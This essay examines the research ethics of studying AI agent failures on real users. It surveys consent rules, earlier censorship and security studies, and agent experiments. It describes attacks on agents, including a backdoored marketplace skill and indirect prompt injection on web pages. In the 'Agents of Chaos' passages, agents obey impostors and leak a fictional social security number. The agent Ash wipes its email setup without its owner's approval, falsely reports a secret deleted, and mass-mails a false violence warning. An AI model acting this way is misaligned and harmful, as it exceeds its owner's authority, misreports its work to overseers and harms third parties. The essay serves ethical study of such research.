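# The research ethics of studying AI agent failures on real users

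## The people affected when a deployed agent is studied

The research ethics of studying AI agent failures concerns what researchers owe to the people whose computers, accounts and money a study may affect. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly placed a harmless backdoor in an online marketplace of add-ons for an AI assistant, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the test, the technology news site The Stack reported. When the code ran, developers saw a message that a successful attack had been carried out "harmlessly", according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. Medicine and psychology have rules for research on people who have not agreed to it, developed after studies hurt people. Computing has borrowed these rules, but they fit unevenly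 because the researcher works directly with a program and only indirectly with the people it affects.

### Why an agent's failure lands on its user

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, running code or buying things. A deployed agent is one in ordinary use by people outside the research team. The assistant in O'Reilly's test, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an extreme case. It runs all the time on the user's own hardware, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal, and starts tasks without being asked. It often has root access, which lets it change anything on the machine. O'Reilly told 404 Media that agents are useful because of their access, since they need files to help with code, credentials to act for someone, and the power to run commands.

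A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that fails may already have acted as the user. The bank or mail server receives valid credentials and usually cannot distinguish the person's orders from the program's. How much the user can lose depends on the agent's permissions. For example, an agent that can only read code may leak it but cannot empty a bank account.

Many agents ask before they act, but users may not be paying attention. O'Reilly told The Stack that by the tenth prompt people click "Allow" without reading. Inspecting the software in advance does not help much. A skill, which is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, can look innocent as text, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it. A researcher who writes a harmless test skill therefore cannot be certain how every stranger's agent will interpret it. The investor Saanya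 Ojha observed that Clawdbot "hands the liability back to the user". O'Reilly thought the question of who is legally responsible for a compromised agent's emails and code was completely untested.

### The parties and the four kinds of study

Four parties have a stake in a study of a deployed agent. The provider is the company or project that makes the agent, its model or its marketplace. The user is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose accounts it uses. A third party is anyone else the agent affects, such as a colleague whose messages are in the user's inbox or a shopkeeper who fills a mistaken order. The researcher may work for a university, for a company or alone. These roles can overlap. A provider that tests its own product is also the researcher, and a researcher who launches an agent becomes its user.

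A live study involves deployed agents or people outside the research team. The researcher can observe agents, instrument them, attack them, or deploy one.

| Kind of study | What the researcher does | Who carries the risk | Who could consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads the traces agents leave, such as public posts, code changes or session logs, and alters nothing | Users and third parties whose private affairs appear in the traces | Users, for their own logs; third parties in the logs, if the researcher can find them |
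| Instrument | Adds recording software or a modified component to an agent that someone uses | The user, and everyone whose messages pass through the agent | The user, who cannot speak for correspondents |
| Attack | Gives an agent hostile input, or offers it a hostile add-on, to see whether it fails | The user first, then anyone whose data or systems the agent can reach | Users whom the researcher recruits beforehand; in practice nobody, if the researcher does not know whose agents will respond |
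| Send an agent out | Runs the researcher's own agent among the public | Third parties who receive its messages, orders or code | The recipients, though asking them first may change how they behave |

A study can move from one row of the table to another. A honeypot, a decoy system that researchers put online to study its visitors, counts as observation if it only records visits. It becomes an attack once its pages carry instructions for the visiting agent. Tests on the researchers' own machines with invented data don't belong in any row unless something gets out of the test environment.

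### The Belmont and Menlo principles

The ethical vocabulary for judging these studies comes from medicine. In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to set out principles for research on people, and its answer was *The Belmont Report* of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. Among the abuses behind it was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after a cure was available. The commission named three principles:

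- *Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it calls for informed consent, which needs adequate information, comprehension and a voluntary choice.
- *Beneficence* means doing no harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as the study permits.
- *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned specifically against choosing subjects because they are easy to get hold of or to manipulate.

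In *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), a working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security adapted these three principles to computing and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Its requirements for a study go further than the original's in several places that matter for agents.

Under the principle of respect for persons, researchers must consider people whom the research affects but does not target. Consent to one use of data does not extend to another, and one member's consent does not bind the rest of a group. So when a user volunteers an agent for a study, that does not mean the people who write to that user have consented. Dittrich and Kenneally allow the owner of a network or platform to give permission on behalf of its customers when a researcher cannot practicably reach each of them. This is a form of gatekeeper permission, which comes from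 whoever controls a platform or organisation. It deserves less weight than consent because the gatekeeper has its own business interests and does not bear the customers' risk.

To apply the principle of beneficence, researchers start by listing everyone the study might affect and estimating the harm and benefit to each. The principle allows some risk. The report gives the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software behind several layers of protection and might still accidentally infect someone else's computer. A review board should compare that risk with the risks of everyday computing and with what the study could teach. The researcher shares the board's responsibility for identifying risks and should prepare for things going wrong, for instance by listing whom to notify. For an attack on deployed agents, this means having, at a minimum, a way to stop the attack and a way to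 reach the people it has affected.

The principle of justice rules out choosing research subjects because they are convenient. The users of an open marketplace are convenient subjects when nobody checks what is uploaded. Researchers have a reason to test there if they want to know whether that marketplace is safe, but not if their question is about language models in general.

The fourth principle requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, to be open about methods and results, and to answer for what they do. Agent researchers could easily miss its warning that even if a board waives the need for consent, privacy and trespass statutes may still require the system owner's permission, and the waiver is no defence under those statutes. The working group did not recommend a specific way to enforce these requirements.

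### What US law counts as a human subject

The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with people, sets the enforceable requirements. Its 2018 revision is still in force, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that AI and large-scale health data have renewed questions about whether it protects subjects well enough. The rule requires an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews such research, to approve covered studies in advance unless they are exempt.

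In HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research does at least one of two things. (The rule treats biological specimens alongside information; they do not matter here.)

1. The investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction with the individual, and uses, studies or analyses it.
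2. The investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Intervention covers physical procedures, as well as manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment for research purposes. Interaction is communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect no observation or recording, or if the person supplied it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't be made public. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily work out, whose it is.

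Suppose a researcher publishes a web page containing an indirect prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent reading the page takes it for an instruction. The instruction, to visit a second page, is mild. The researcher records only how many agents follow it. One agent is booking a flight when it reads the page. It follows the instruction, loses its place and never finishes the booking, and its user pays a higher fare the next day.

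The researcher never communicated with that user, so there was no interaction, and the tally contains no names or private information. The page may count as an intervention, since it changed the environment in which the user's agent was working. But the definition also requires information *about* the individual, and the tally is about software. Read literally, the definition implies that the study has no human subject and needs no IRB review, even though the study cost the user money.

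Omitting identifying data protects privacy and helps to take the study outside the rule, but it also leaves the researcher unable to find the traveller and put things right. Mollen (2025) makes the general point in *LLMs beyond the lab*, a philosophical paper on testing AI in real settings, that compensation becomes difficult or impossible if researchers cannot identify whom they have harmed.

Dittrich and Kenneally recognized this difficulty long before agents of this kind existed. They interpreted intervention broadly enough to include manipulating someone's computing devices, and they proposed asking whether a study has "human-harming potential" instead of whether it has human subjects. The flight-booking study plainly has that potential. But their test is guidance, not law, and internet and security research already had disputes over whether studying a system counts as studying people.

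### Minimal risk, waiver and debriefing

If a board does accept that a live study has human subjects, the starting point is informed consent before the study begins. The form may not make subjects give up legal rights or release the researcher from liability for negligence, so a software licence full of disclaimers could not double as one. For a study of strangers' agents the practical question is then whether the board may waive consent. Under the general waiver provision in HHS's text it must find that all of these conditions hold:

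1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it with the information in non-identifiable form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information after taking part.

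Researchers who study deployed agents can often meet the second condition, impracticability. *The Menlo Report* gives comparable cases, such as hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers whose owners no one could realistically contact. But there are five conditions, and the first is much harder to meet.

Minimal risk means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Agents run into hostile web pages every day, but that is a weak reason to treat one more as minimal risk, because the definition also covers magnitude, which depends on what the agent can reach. A researcher who recruits volunteers can ask what permissions their agents have, or restrict them, but one who attacks unknown agents doesn't know their permissions and so cannot give a review board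 a sound upper limit on the damage.

The fifth condition is the legal basis for debriefing, which means telling people afterwards that they were in a study, how and why, and what they can do about it. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, advises researchers who have justifiably deceived participants to debrief them as soon as data collection ends and to correct what they were led to believe. Boards that waive consent often also require researchers to destroy a subject's data on request. Debriefing also has a practical use in agent studies, because a user may need to remove a skill, change a password or check what the agent sent.

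The regulation's "whenever appropriate" allows exceptions. A researcher studying phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords, may argue that learning of the deception would hurt people more than the deception did. Dittrich and Kenneally would have the board weigh that against the value of the knowledge. The argument is weak where an agent may still have the test code installed.

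### Who falls outside the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. McKee notes that virtually all US universities also apply it to their other human research, regardless of funding. Garfinkel's *Beyond IRBs*, a paper published by the US standards institute NIST, contrasts closely regulated academic work with corporate research, which frequently faces no such regulation because it has no federal funding. Independent researchers and most security firms are in the same position. If a professor and a security consultant each put the same test skill in the same marketplace, normally only the professor would have a review board to consult.

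Companies can also avoid ethics review by describing a study as product improvement rather than a search for generalizable knowledge. McKee finds this unconvincing for AI companies because many profess much wider aims, such as making AI safe for humanity. Microsoft Research set up its own review body in 2013, and Google DeepMind did so in 2019. These bodies may do careful work, but a company that creates one voluntarily also decides which studies it reviews.

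Coverage is also patchy inside universities. Dittrich and Kenneally found that computing researchers often never contacted their IRB, because they did not know review was required or believed their work involved no human subjects. They also warned that boards without enough technical expertise might approve a study without recognising its risks. If a project starts without human subjects and its researchers later propose to involve some, an IRB must review the change first. This requirement could apply to a laboratory experiment that moves on to deployed agents, but only if someone recognises that the study now involves people.

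As Mollen describes it, the EU's AI Act sets conditions for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems outside supervised trial schemes, including informed consent, protection for vulnerable groups, deletion of data when someone withdraws, and a registered testing plan. Their advantage over the American rule is that they can bind companies. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that sorts email and books flights does not clearly qualify.

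Uneven coverage also affects people the rules are meant to protect. Mollen points out that a company with no duty to seek consent can collect data that a university could not, and that academics may then use the data if it becomes public. Their study can comply with its own rules even though nobody asked the people in the data for their consent.

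## What earlier internet and security studies taught about consent and review

Internet and security researchers argued about experiments on other people's machines well before AI agents existed. In most of these disputes, the researchers had a defensible aim and had consulted a review board, but their colleagues or the people affected still objected. The best documented case is Encore, a system that used strangers' browsers to detect web censorship.

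### How Encore worked

To find out whether a government blocks a website, someone usually has to try to open it from inside the country. Volunteers can do this, but they are hard to recruit and may be taking a personal risk. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, avoided recruitment by using an ordinary feature of the web. A page can include images and other material from different sites, and the visitor's browser fetches them without asking. The system had four steps:

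1. The owner of an ordinary website added one line of code to a page.
2. When someone opened the page, the code made their browser request a small object, such as an image, from a site that might be censored.
3. Browsers prevent a page from reading most material that belongs to another site, but they do reveal whether an image loaded.
4. The code reported the result to the researchers, who worked out the visitor's country from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

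The visitor saw none of this. At least 17 site owners installed the code, and by January 2015 the researchers had collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, including more than 100 each from Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

The method needed many measurements because a page can also fail to load when the connection is bad. Burnett and Feamster assumed that at least 70% of requests would succeed without filtering. They counted a site as filtered in a region only if so few requests succeeded there that the chance of it was 5% or less under that assumption, and if other regions showed no such shortfall. Asking every visitor for consent first would have left them with far fewer measurements.

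Visitors risked appearing in a censor's records as having tried to open a banned page. When collection began in March 2014, the list had more than 300 addresses, and some visitors' browsers requested them. The team cut the list in April because the data were too sparse, and again in May out of ethical concern. The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers contact all the time because so many pages include their buttons and videos. The textbook *Bit by Bit* attributes this restriction to conversations about the project's ethics.

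The restriction made Encore safer but less informative. Its published measurements confirmed well-known blocking, such as that of YouTube in Pakistan, Iran and China. Researchers would have learned more from testing obscure sites, such as those of human rights groups, but those were the riskiest for a stranger's browser to request.

### What the review boards and the conference decided

Before collection started, the review board at Georgia Tech told the team informally that Encore was not human subjects research. The team asked for a formal review only after reviewers at a measurement conference expressed doubts. In September 2014, six months after the first measurements, the board officially declined to review the project. Princeton's board, consulted when Feamster moved there, agreed in February 2015 that there were no human subjects. Both boards reasoned that Encore did not collect or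 analyse personally identifiable information. That is debatable, because Encore recorded IP addresses. Narayanan and Zevenbergen pointed out in *No Encore for Encore?* that US regulators treat these as identifiers under health privacy rules.

SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networking, accepted the paper but, for the first time, printed a statement from its program committee above the abstract. The committee wrote that it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their review boards, and added that the boards "did not flag the research as unethical". That was accurate but not very reassuring, because the boards had decided that the project was outside their remit and never assessed its ethics. The committee did not endorse the technique or the experiments. It proposed that future guidelines bar experiments that expose users to "an appreciable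 risk of substantial harm absent informed consent".

Narayanan and Zevenbergen list three objections from the committee's public review. The first was that Encore's requests, unlike those made by advertising trackers, did not even notionally reflect what the user set out to do. The second was that users in a country without due process might suffer reprisals. The third was that most people for whom censorship is a real issue would probably refuse to take part.

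The third objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to skip consent. If the committee was right, Encore had too many subjects to ask, and those subjects would have refused if asked. Only their number is an argument for a waiver. There is little evidence of what people would have said. A survey by Stuart Schechter found that most respondents considered unrestricted use of Encore highly unethical. Burnett and Feamster replied that the survey had not explained the risks of ordinary browsing, the benefits of the research or the safer ways of running it.

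### The case against asking, and the replies

Burnett and Feamster did not seek consent, partly because they would have had to explain cross-origin requests and web tracking to people in many languages. Fewer people would have taken part, leaving the field dependent on activists who put themselves in danger. They also argued that consent relieves the researcher of some responsibility without making users safer. It may even increase the danger, because a person who has agreed to a measurement can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. Unwitting users have some cover because malware and trackers already send traffic that users do not control.

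The deniability argument has some force, but it assumes that the authorities will listen to the excuse. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubted that deniability would protect someone in a country without fair trials. They also found the comparison with advertisers unconvincing, because commercial tracking already violates what people expect of their browsers, and researchers who take it as their standard join an "ethical race to the bottom". The same reply applies to the argument that agents already encounter hostile pages every day.

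The available evidence about the risk of real harm is mildly encouraging. According to a summary published by Lantern of a 2015 paper on measuring internet filtering, the authorities did not arrest or intimidate any participating user in more than ten years of tests in 77 countries. Roger Dingledine, who led the Tor Project, an organisation that develops anonymity software, saw little reprisal against people who only read censored material. But participants in the filtering tests knew they were taking part and could report trouble. If the police had questioned an Encore visitor, neither the visitor nor the police would have known that a research project was responsible, and the researchers would probably never have heard of it.

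A study that doesn't ask for consent can still notify people and let them opt out, which Encore did only in part. Its own website had a notice at the bottom of the page and a way to opt out. The legal scholar Jonathan Mayer considered Encore lawful under US computer law partly because it stopped collecting from anyone who objected. However, the project told other site owners that it believed they had no obligation to inform their visitors. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suggested prominent notices on every participating site and a plain account of the risks. A notice would not have amounted to consent, since the browser might already have made its request, but visitors needed to know about the opt-out to use it.

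### Other ways to measure censorship

Censorship researchers disagreed about whom to put at risk. In *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent*, a discussion on a developers' mailing list, Roya Ensafi (posting as royaen, 2014) thought that recruiting volunteers could be worse than measuring without them, because a government might regard a volunteer who runs a device for foreign researchers as a spy. She preferred to test connections remotely, between machines whose owners had no part in the study. The Internet Measurement Conference had rejected her paper on ethical grounds despite good technical reviews. The usual objections to her approach were that the machines' owners had not consented and that a censor might think the two machines were communicating on purpose. She considered the second unlikely because her method never completed a connection or transferred any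 data.

In the same discussion, Wright (2015) addressed the developers of OONI, a project that relies on volunteers to measure censorship. He wrote that some measurements cannot be made without compromising users' safety, and that researchers sometimes have to accept less accurate data. Wright found it "deeply worrying" that a developer had described the project's freedom from university review as a slight advantage. He saw a review board as a second group of people thinking about risks and benefits, which well-meaning researchers need as much as anyone.

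Researchers did find other designs. One was Augur, a system built by a team that included Ensafi and Feamster, which checks remotely whether two points on the internet can reach each other. Many machines number the packets they send with a single running counter. Augur sends a website a forged request that appears to come from such a machine, then checks the machine's counter to see whether the website's reply got through. This can make the machine's owner look like someone trying to visit the site. In *Augur*, Pearce, Ensafi and colleagues therefore used only machines at least two network hops from the end of a route, which are more likely to be routers than personal laptops. They acknowledged that this was not foolproof and that a censor might blame a network operator. Augur covered nearly 180 countries in 17 days. It could detect fewer kinds of blocking than a device inside the country,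 but it did not need anyone's browser.

In *ICLab*, Niaki, Cho and colleagues (2019) ran 264 of their 281 measurement points through commercial VPNs, which relay a customer's traffic through servers in other countries. They reasoned that a VPN company knows the risks of operating in a country and would not put a server where its staff might be punished for what customers do. Volunteers ran the other 17. The team obtained the volunteers' informed consent, stayed in contact with them, watched the political situation and decided not to recruit in countries such as Iran and Syria.

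ICLab's review board also concluded that the project was not human subjects research, because it collected no identifying information about the volunteers. The boards therefore reached the same conclusion about a study that sought consent from people in safer countries and a study that sought none. Evidently, one can infer very little about how a team treats people from a "not human subjects" finding.

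The safer design limited ICLab's coverage. It reached 62 countries, only eight of them politically "not free", and its VPN servers sat in data centres, which may experience less censorship than homes do. ICLab still collected useful data, including traces of malware spreading through routers in Brazil ten days before the earliest public report that Niaki and colleagues knew of, but nobody was analysing the data quickly enough to warn people. More recently, *ProtoScan* (2025) ran its measurements from outside the censoring countries. This works where the censor also reacts to incoming traffic, and it reduces the number of third parties involved.

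None of these systems could do everything Encore was designed to do. But they show that when researchers say they could not have asked for consent, the claim usually applies to only one method, and that reviewers should also consider what a different method could have found.

### Ethics sections in measurement papers

The network researchers Partridge and Allman responded to disputes like this one with a modest proposal. Every paper based on measurements should publish a section on ethical considerations, even if it only states that there are none. They suggested four questions for authors:

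1. Could collecting the data reasonably be expected to cause tangible harm to anyone's well-being, and if so, what did the authors do about it?
2. If somebody else collected the data, has anyone discussed the ethics of the collection? If not, the authors should do so.
3. Could current techniques extract private information about individuals from the data, and how are the authors protecting it?
4. Does the work raise any other ethical issues?

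The first question asks about harm to anyone, which avoids the argument about human subjects. Partridge and Allman deliberately left out review boards, which they did not consider a substitute for the field's own judgment. They also left out the ethics of publishing results that someone might misuse. They thought that direct consent was impossible for most internet measurement and that researchers would have to manage without it. They noted that a university can agree to measurements on its own network, but not on behalf of people elsewhere whom the measurements reach. They hoped for a collection of published examples from which shared norms could develop.

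The weakness of the idea is that a conference committee reads the section after the experiment is over, so it can refuse to publish the paper but cannot prevent the harm. Narayanan and Zevenbergen made the same complaint about committee oversight in general. They added that these committees rarely include ethicists and disband after each conference, so their experience is lost.

Researchers do seem to read the ethics sections of papers. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), Amin, Athar and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in one European group and found that ethics sections in leading papers, along with supervisors and colleagues, guided them more than *The Menlo Report* did. The researchers also called many of these sections inconsistent or performative, and thought that review boards often approved projects without understanding them. One group cannot represent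 a whole field, but its members described the same mismatch that Encore had exposed a decade earlier.

### Hypocrite commits

The people at risk in Encore affected what the study measured only by visiting a page. In the best-known dispute in open-source security, the researchers were testing the judgment of the people they put at risk.

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and on Android phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers known as maintainers decide whether to accept it. Security researchers at the University of Minnesota suspected that an attacker could get harmful code past this review. According to *Do Know Harm*, an opinion article on research with online communities, they submitted patches, later known as "hypocrite commits", that concealed potentially malicious bugs, and they stopped the process before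 anyone applied them. The researchers did not ask the reviewers or the wider community for consent, because people who know about a test may behave differently. The university's review board decided afterwards that consent had not been needed, because the researchers were studying the system and not the people.

The maintainers were furious. The researchers had taken up the maintainers' time without permission, and the bogus patches had distorted the figures they used to see which parts of the code attracted genuine interest. The maintainers also considered the exercise pointless, because patch review was not designed to stop malicious contributors. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, and the kernel community banned them from submitting patches until the matter was settled. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board examined the submissions in 2021 and concluded that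 the reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch.

The board's reasoning is difficult to defend, because the "system" consisted of people reading code and deciding whether to trust the sender. Narayanan and Zevenbergen discuss a test, devised by Garfinkel, of whether an experiment would still be useful if a random process had generated the data instead of a human. With random acceptances and rejections, the Linux study would have measured nothing, which shows that it was about people. Encore would have worked very well with robots opening web pages at random, perhaps better than it did with people, yet it could have put people in danger. The test therefore identifies studies about people, but it can miss studies that endanger people without being about them.

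The Minnesota researchers had a real argument for deception, since a warning would have spoiled the test and many people depend on the kernel. *Do Know Harm* concedes that if maintainers had been ignoring a serious weakness, the benefit of exposing it could have justified deceiving them. It also describes a better design, in which the researchers would have approached a few community leaders beforehand. The reviewers would still have been unaware of the test, but someone on their side would have known about it and could have helped choose a question that the community wanted answered. This is gatekeeper permission, which has the limits described earlier, but it would have interfered very little with the study.

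Asking a community can also work on a larger scale. In one study the same article describes, a review board had approved interviews with Wikipedia editors. When the researchers posted invitations on the editors' talk pages, some editors objected that those pages were for work on the encyclopedia, and the team abandoned the study. Members of the team then drew up research guidelines with editors. In later projects they published their plans on Wikipedia, revised them in response to comments and started only when there was consensus. Some communities, including ones that spread misinformation, will refuse any scrutiny, and according to the article, researchers may sometimes have to go ahead anyway. The company that owns an agent marketplace with poor security might refuse for similar reasons, and its refusal would be weak evidence of what its users would want.

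### Emails to website owners, and research on Tor users

A smaller intrusion caused a comparable uproar in 2021. Researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands were studying how websites handled privacy laws that give people a right to see the data held about them. They sent emails from invented people asking how each site dealt with such requests. The emails cited the law and mentioned a deadline for replying. A large company could pass them to its lawyers, but some recipients who ran small sites as a hobby thought they were facing a legal claim and worried about the cost. Princeton's review board had again found that the research did not involve human subjects. Jonathan Mayer, who had judged Encore lawful and who led this study, apologised publicly. The team told recipients to disregard the emails and promised to delete the responses.

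The researchers were asking about company procedures, so in a sense they were studying institutions. But a person had to read each email and decide how to respond. The researchers seem to have assumed that each email would go to a compliance department. Someone studying AI agents can make the same mistake by assuming that every agent on a marketplace belongs to a developer with a separate machine for testing.

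Users of Tor had much more to lose, because some of them could go to prison if they were identified. Tor is a volunteer-run network that hides who is visiting which site by passing traffic through a chain of relays. In July 2014 the Tor Project announced that someone had used a group of relays for about five months to try to unmask people who used or ran hidden services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. The Project could not tell whom the attack had exposed, so it advised everyone who had used these services in that period to assume they were affected. It later attributed the attack to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2016 a US federal judge confirmed that the university's Software Engineering Institute had identified a criminal defendant's IP address during Tor research funded by the Department of Defense, and that law enforcement had obtained the address by subpoena.

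The relays could not single out criminals, which weakens the argument that catching one justifies the research. The case also shows that researchers do not fully control their data, because a court can order them to hand over records they promised to keep confidential. This is a strong reason to avoid collecting identifying data about people in danger, but doing so conflicts with the need, discussed earlier, to find people whom a study has harmed.

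Researchers have also protected Tor users without experimenting on them. In *Spoiled Onions* (2014), Philipp Winter and colleagues sent their own test traffic through the relays where connections leave the network, which put no one else's traffic at risk. They discovered relays that were spying on the test traffic or tampering with it.

### When researchers really are studying the system

The claim "we study the system, not the people" is sometimes true. Amin and colleagues interviewed one researcher who worked on a closed testbed that carried nobody else's traffic, and another who used public announcements of the routes that internet traffic takes, which involve people only remotely. Requiring individual consent for work like this would be unreasonable. A third interviewee calculated that scanning the whole internet would have required him to contact the administrators of 60,000 networks.

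Researchers may discover during a study that their data reveal more about people than they expected. One interviewee said the team found out only during the analysis that the data held more than they had meant to collect, sometimes including content about people hidden in the metadata. Another could tell from attack logs that a device was an internet telephone in the Middle East, which narrows down who might own it. Researchers therefore have to check again, once the data arrive, whether they include information about people.

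The claim that a study examines systems, not people, failed for different reasons in the disputed cases. The Linux researchers were measuring human judgment. The Princeton and Radboud researchers made people do work and caused them worry. The Encore team could fairly say that its findings were about censors, but it obtained them through other people's equipment, and those people would have faced any consequences. The claim addresses what a study's findings are about but not who is exposed to its risks.

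A deployed agent is more like the browsers used in Encore than like the Linux reviewers. A researcher may sincerely want to learn only about the software, as in the flight-booking example, but still be acting through a tool that a stranger relies on.

Defenders of live studies also argue that the danger already existed. Two botnet studies that Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe show the limits of this argument. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. In *Spamalytics* (2008), researchers took control of an existing botnet to study its spam campaigns. The owners of the hijacked machines were already victims, and asking them all for consent was hardly possible. The anonymous creators of the Carna botnet, by contrast, broke into more than 400,000 routers and other devices that still had their default passwords, and used them to survey the internet. Those owners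 were already vulnerable, but the researchers themselves broke in. Planting a hostile skill in a marketplace to show that others could do so is closer to Carna, even if the code is harmless.

### What research on bystanders offers instead

Medical researchers have had to consider people who are not subjects of a study but might be harmed by it. The clearest case is a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Volunteers who consent might go on to infect people who had no chance to consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rules for such trials and considers how to apply them to online research, including the Linux study.

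Researchers have to assess the risk to third parties during planning and approval, and build protections against it into the design. They isolate volunteers who are infectious, keep the pathogen contained and monitor for spread. They tell volunteers about the risk to others when obtaining consent. More general rules require them to show that no safer method would answer the question, to use the lowest dose that works and to have the facilities to treat anyone who falls ill. The guidelines treat outbreaks as a greater concern where health services might be unable to contain one.

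Much of this carries over to agents. If volunteers let researchers attack the agents that handle their email, the volunteers' correspondents are the bystanders. Blocking outgoing messages during the test serves the same purpose as isolation, and using the mildest instruction that would reveal the flaw corresponds to giving the lowest dose. The researchers would also need a way to detect anything that escaped and someone ready to deal with it. These measures don't require the correspondents' consent, so they are more practical than a rule that everyone affected must agree.

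Sen and colleagues point out that studies of online communities usually have less control over exposure than medical trials do, and it is hard to isolate an agent that a stranger is using for real work. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, argues that research on technology in open settings cannot simply adopt existing norms, because researchers often cannot uphold consent and the right to withdraw there without severely altering the research. He wants new rules and independent oversight for such studies.

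The medical rules also assume that someone at the centre of the study has consented, but no one in Encore had. Visitors' browsers carried out every measurement and any suspicion would have fallen on the visitors, so they were subjects of the experiment rather than bystanders. The same is true of strangers whose agents a researcher attacks, so rules designed for bystanders cannot by themselves justify studying these people without their consent.

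## Testing agents on researchers' own systems and with volunteers

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running the agents themselves, filling the accounts with invented data, and recruiting testers who know what they are testing. Most research on agent safety already avoids involving strangers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, 34 of which run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from real systems. But a sandbox often leaves out things that make a deployed agent risky, such as a working email account or several people giving it orders at once. So in 2026 several teams connected their own agents to real services.

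### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the most open-ended of these experiments. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, the later name of the assistant in O'Reilly's marketplace test. Each agent had an email account, a memory stored in text files, unrestricted use of a command line, and access to a private Discord server. The agents ran on rented virtual machines because OpenClaw, when run on a personal computer, can by default reach every file and password on it.

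The agents' first task was to send greetings to members of the laboratory, whose names the team supplied. The team then invited everyone in the laboratory, and interested collaborators, to try to break the agents. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Participation was voluntary, although a junior member of a laboratory may find it awkward to refuse. The testers mostly used ordinary conversation, in which they impersonated people, invented urgency or tried to make an agent apologise for something.

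Ten of the eleven main case studies describe failures, and the other describes two agents helping each other download papers. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, started background processes that would never end, and stored so much email that the mail server stopped working. One agent accepted an impostor who had only changed their display name and opened a new chat. In another five cases, agents mostly resisted, for example by refusing to forge an email's sender.

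In one failure, Shapira asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and then reset it without consulting its owner, Chris Wendler. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Wendler could still see the message in the online mailbox, and he had to reinstall the software.

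In another test, the team invented a freelance designer and put his bank details, social security number and medical history into an agent's mailbox. The agent refused a tester's direct request for the social security number. When the tester asked for the complete emails instead, the agent sent everything, including the number. Because the designer was fictional, the team could demonstrate a serious privacy failure without putting anyone's privacy at risk.

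The virtual machines limited what the agents could damage, but not whom they could contact. Ash had an account on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. It posted about the secret there and published a write-up of its first week of emailing that named six laboratory members without their consent. Acquaintances outside the laboratory later told the team that someone else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Shapira's password.

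The most troubling case came after the two weeks ended. Shapira impersonated Wendler, told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and some other people too. It would also have posted the warning on Moltbook if the network had not suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, participants were asking Shapira about the message. Some recipients may have recognised the name, which is Hebrew for the villain of the Book of Esther, but others may have been frightened. Participants had agreed to test agents, but that did not mean they had agreed to receive a false warning of violence, and recipients outside the group had not agreed to anything.

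In the ethics statement of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues argue that the most urgent harms of AI come from powerful states and companies that deploy it deliberately. The statement does not discuss the participants or the people outside the laboratory. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider who was at fault when Ash wiped its email setup, but leave the question open. The candidates are the person who asked, the agent, the owner, OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model. Fault may be hard to assign for a deployed agent, but in this experiment the person who asked was one of the researchers, and the research team was responsible for the consequences.

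The harm that Shapira and colleagues report was minor, and they could have prevented most of what spread beyond the experiment by letting the agents write only to approved addresses. Nearly all the case studies would still have been possible.

### Real services with invented victims

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, kept much tighter control. They used a single OpenClaw installation on their own computer and connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. Stripe ran in test mode, so no money moved. Every email went to an address the researchers controlled, and an automatic backup restored the files after each test.

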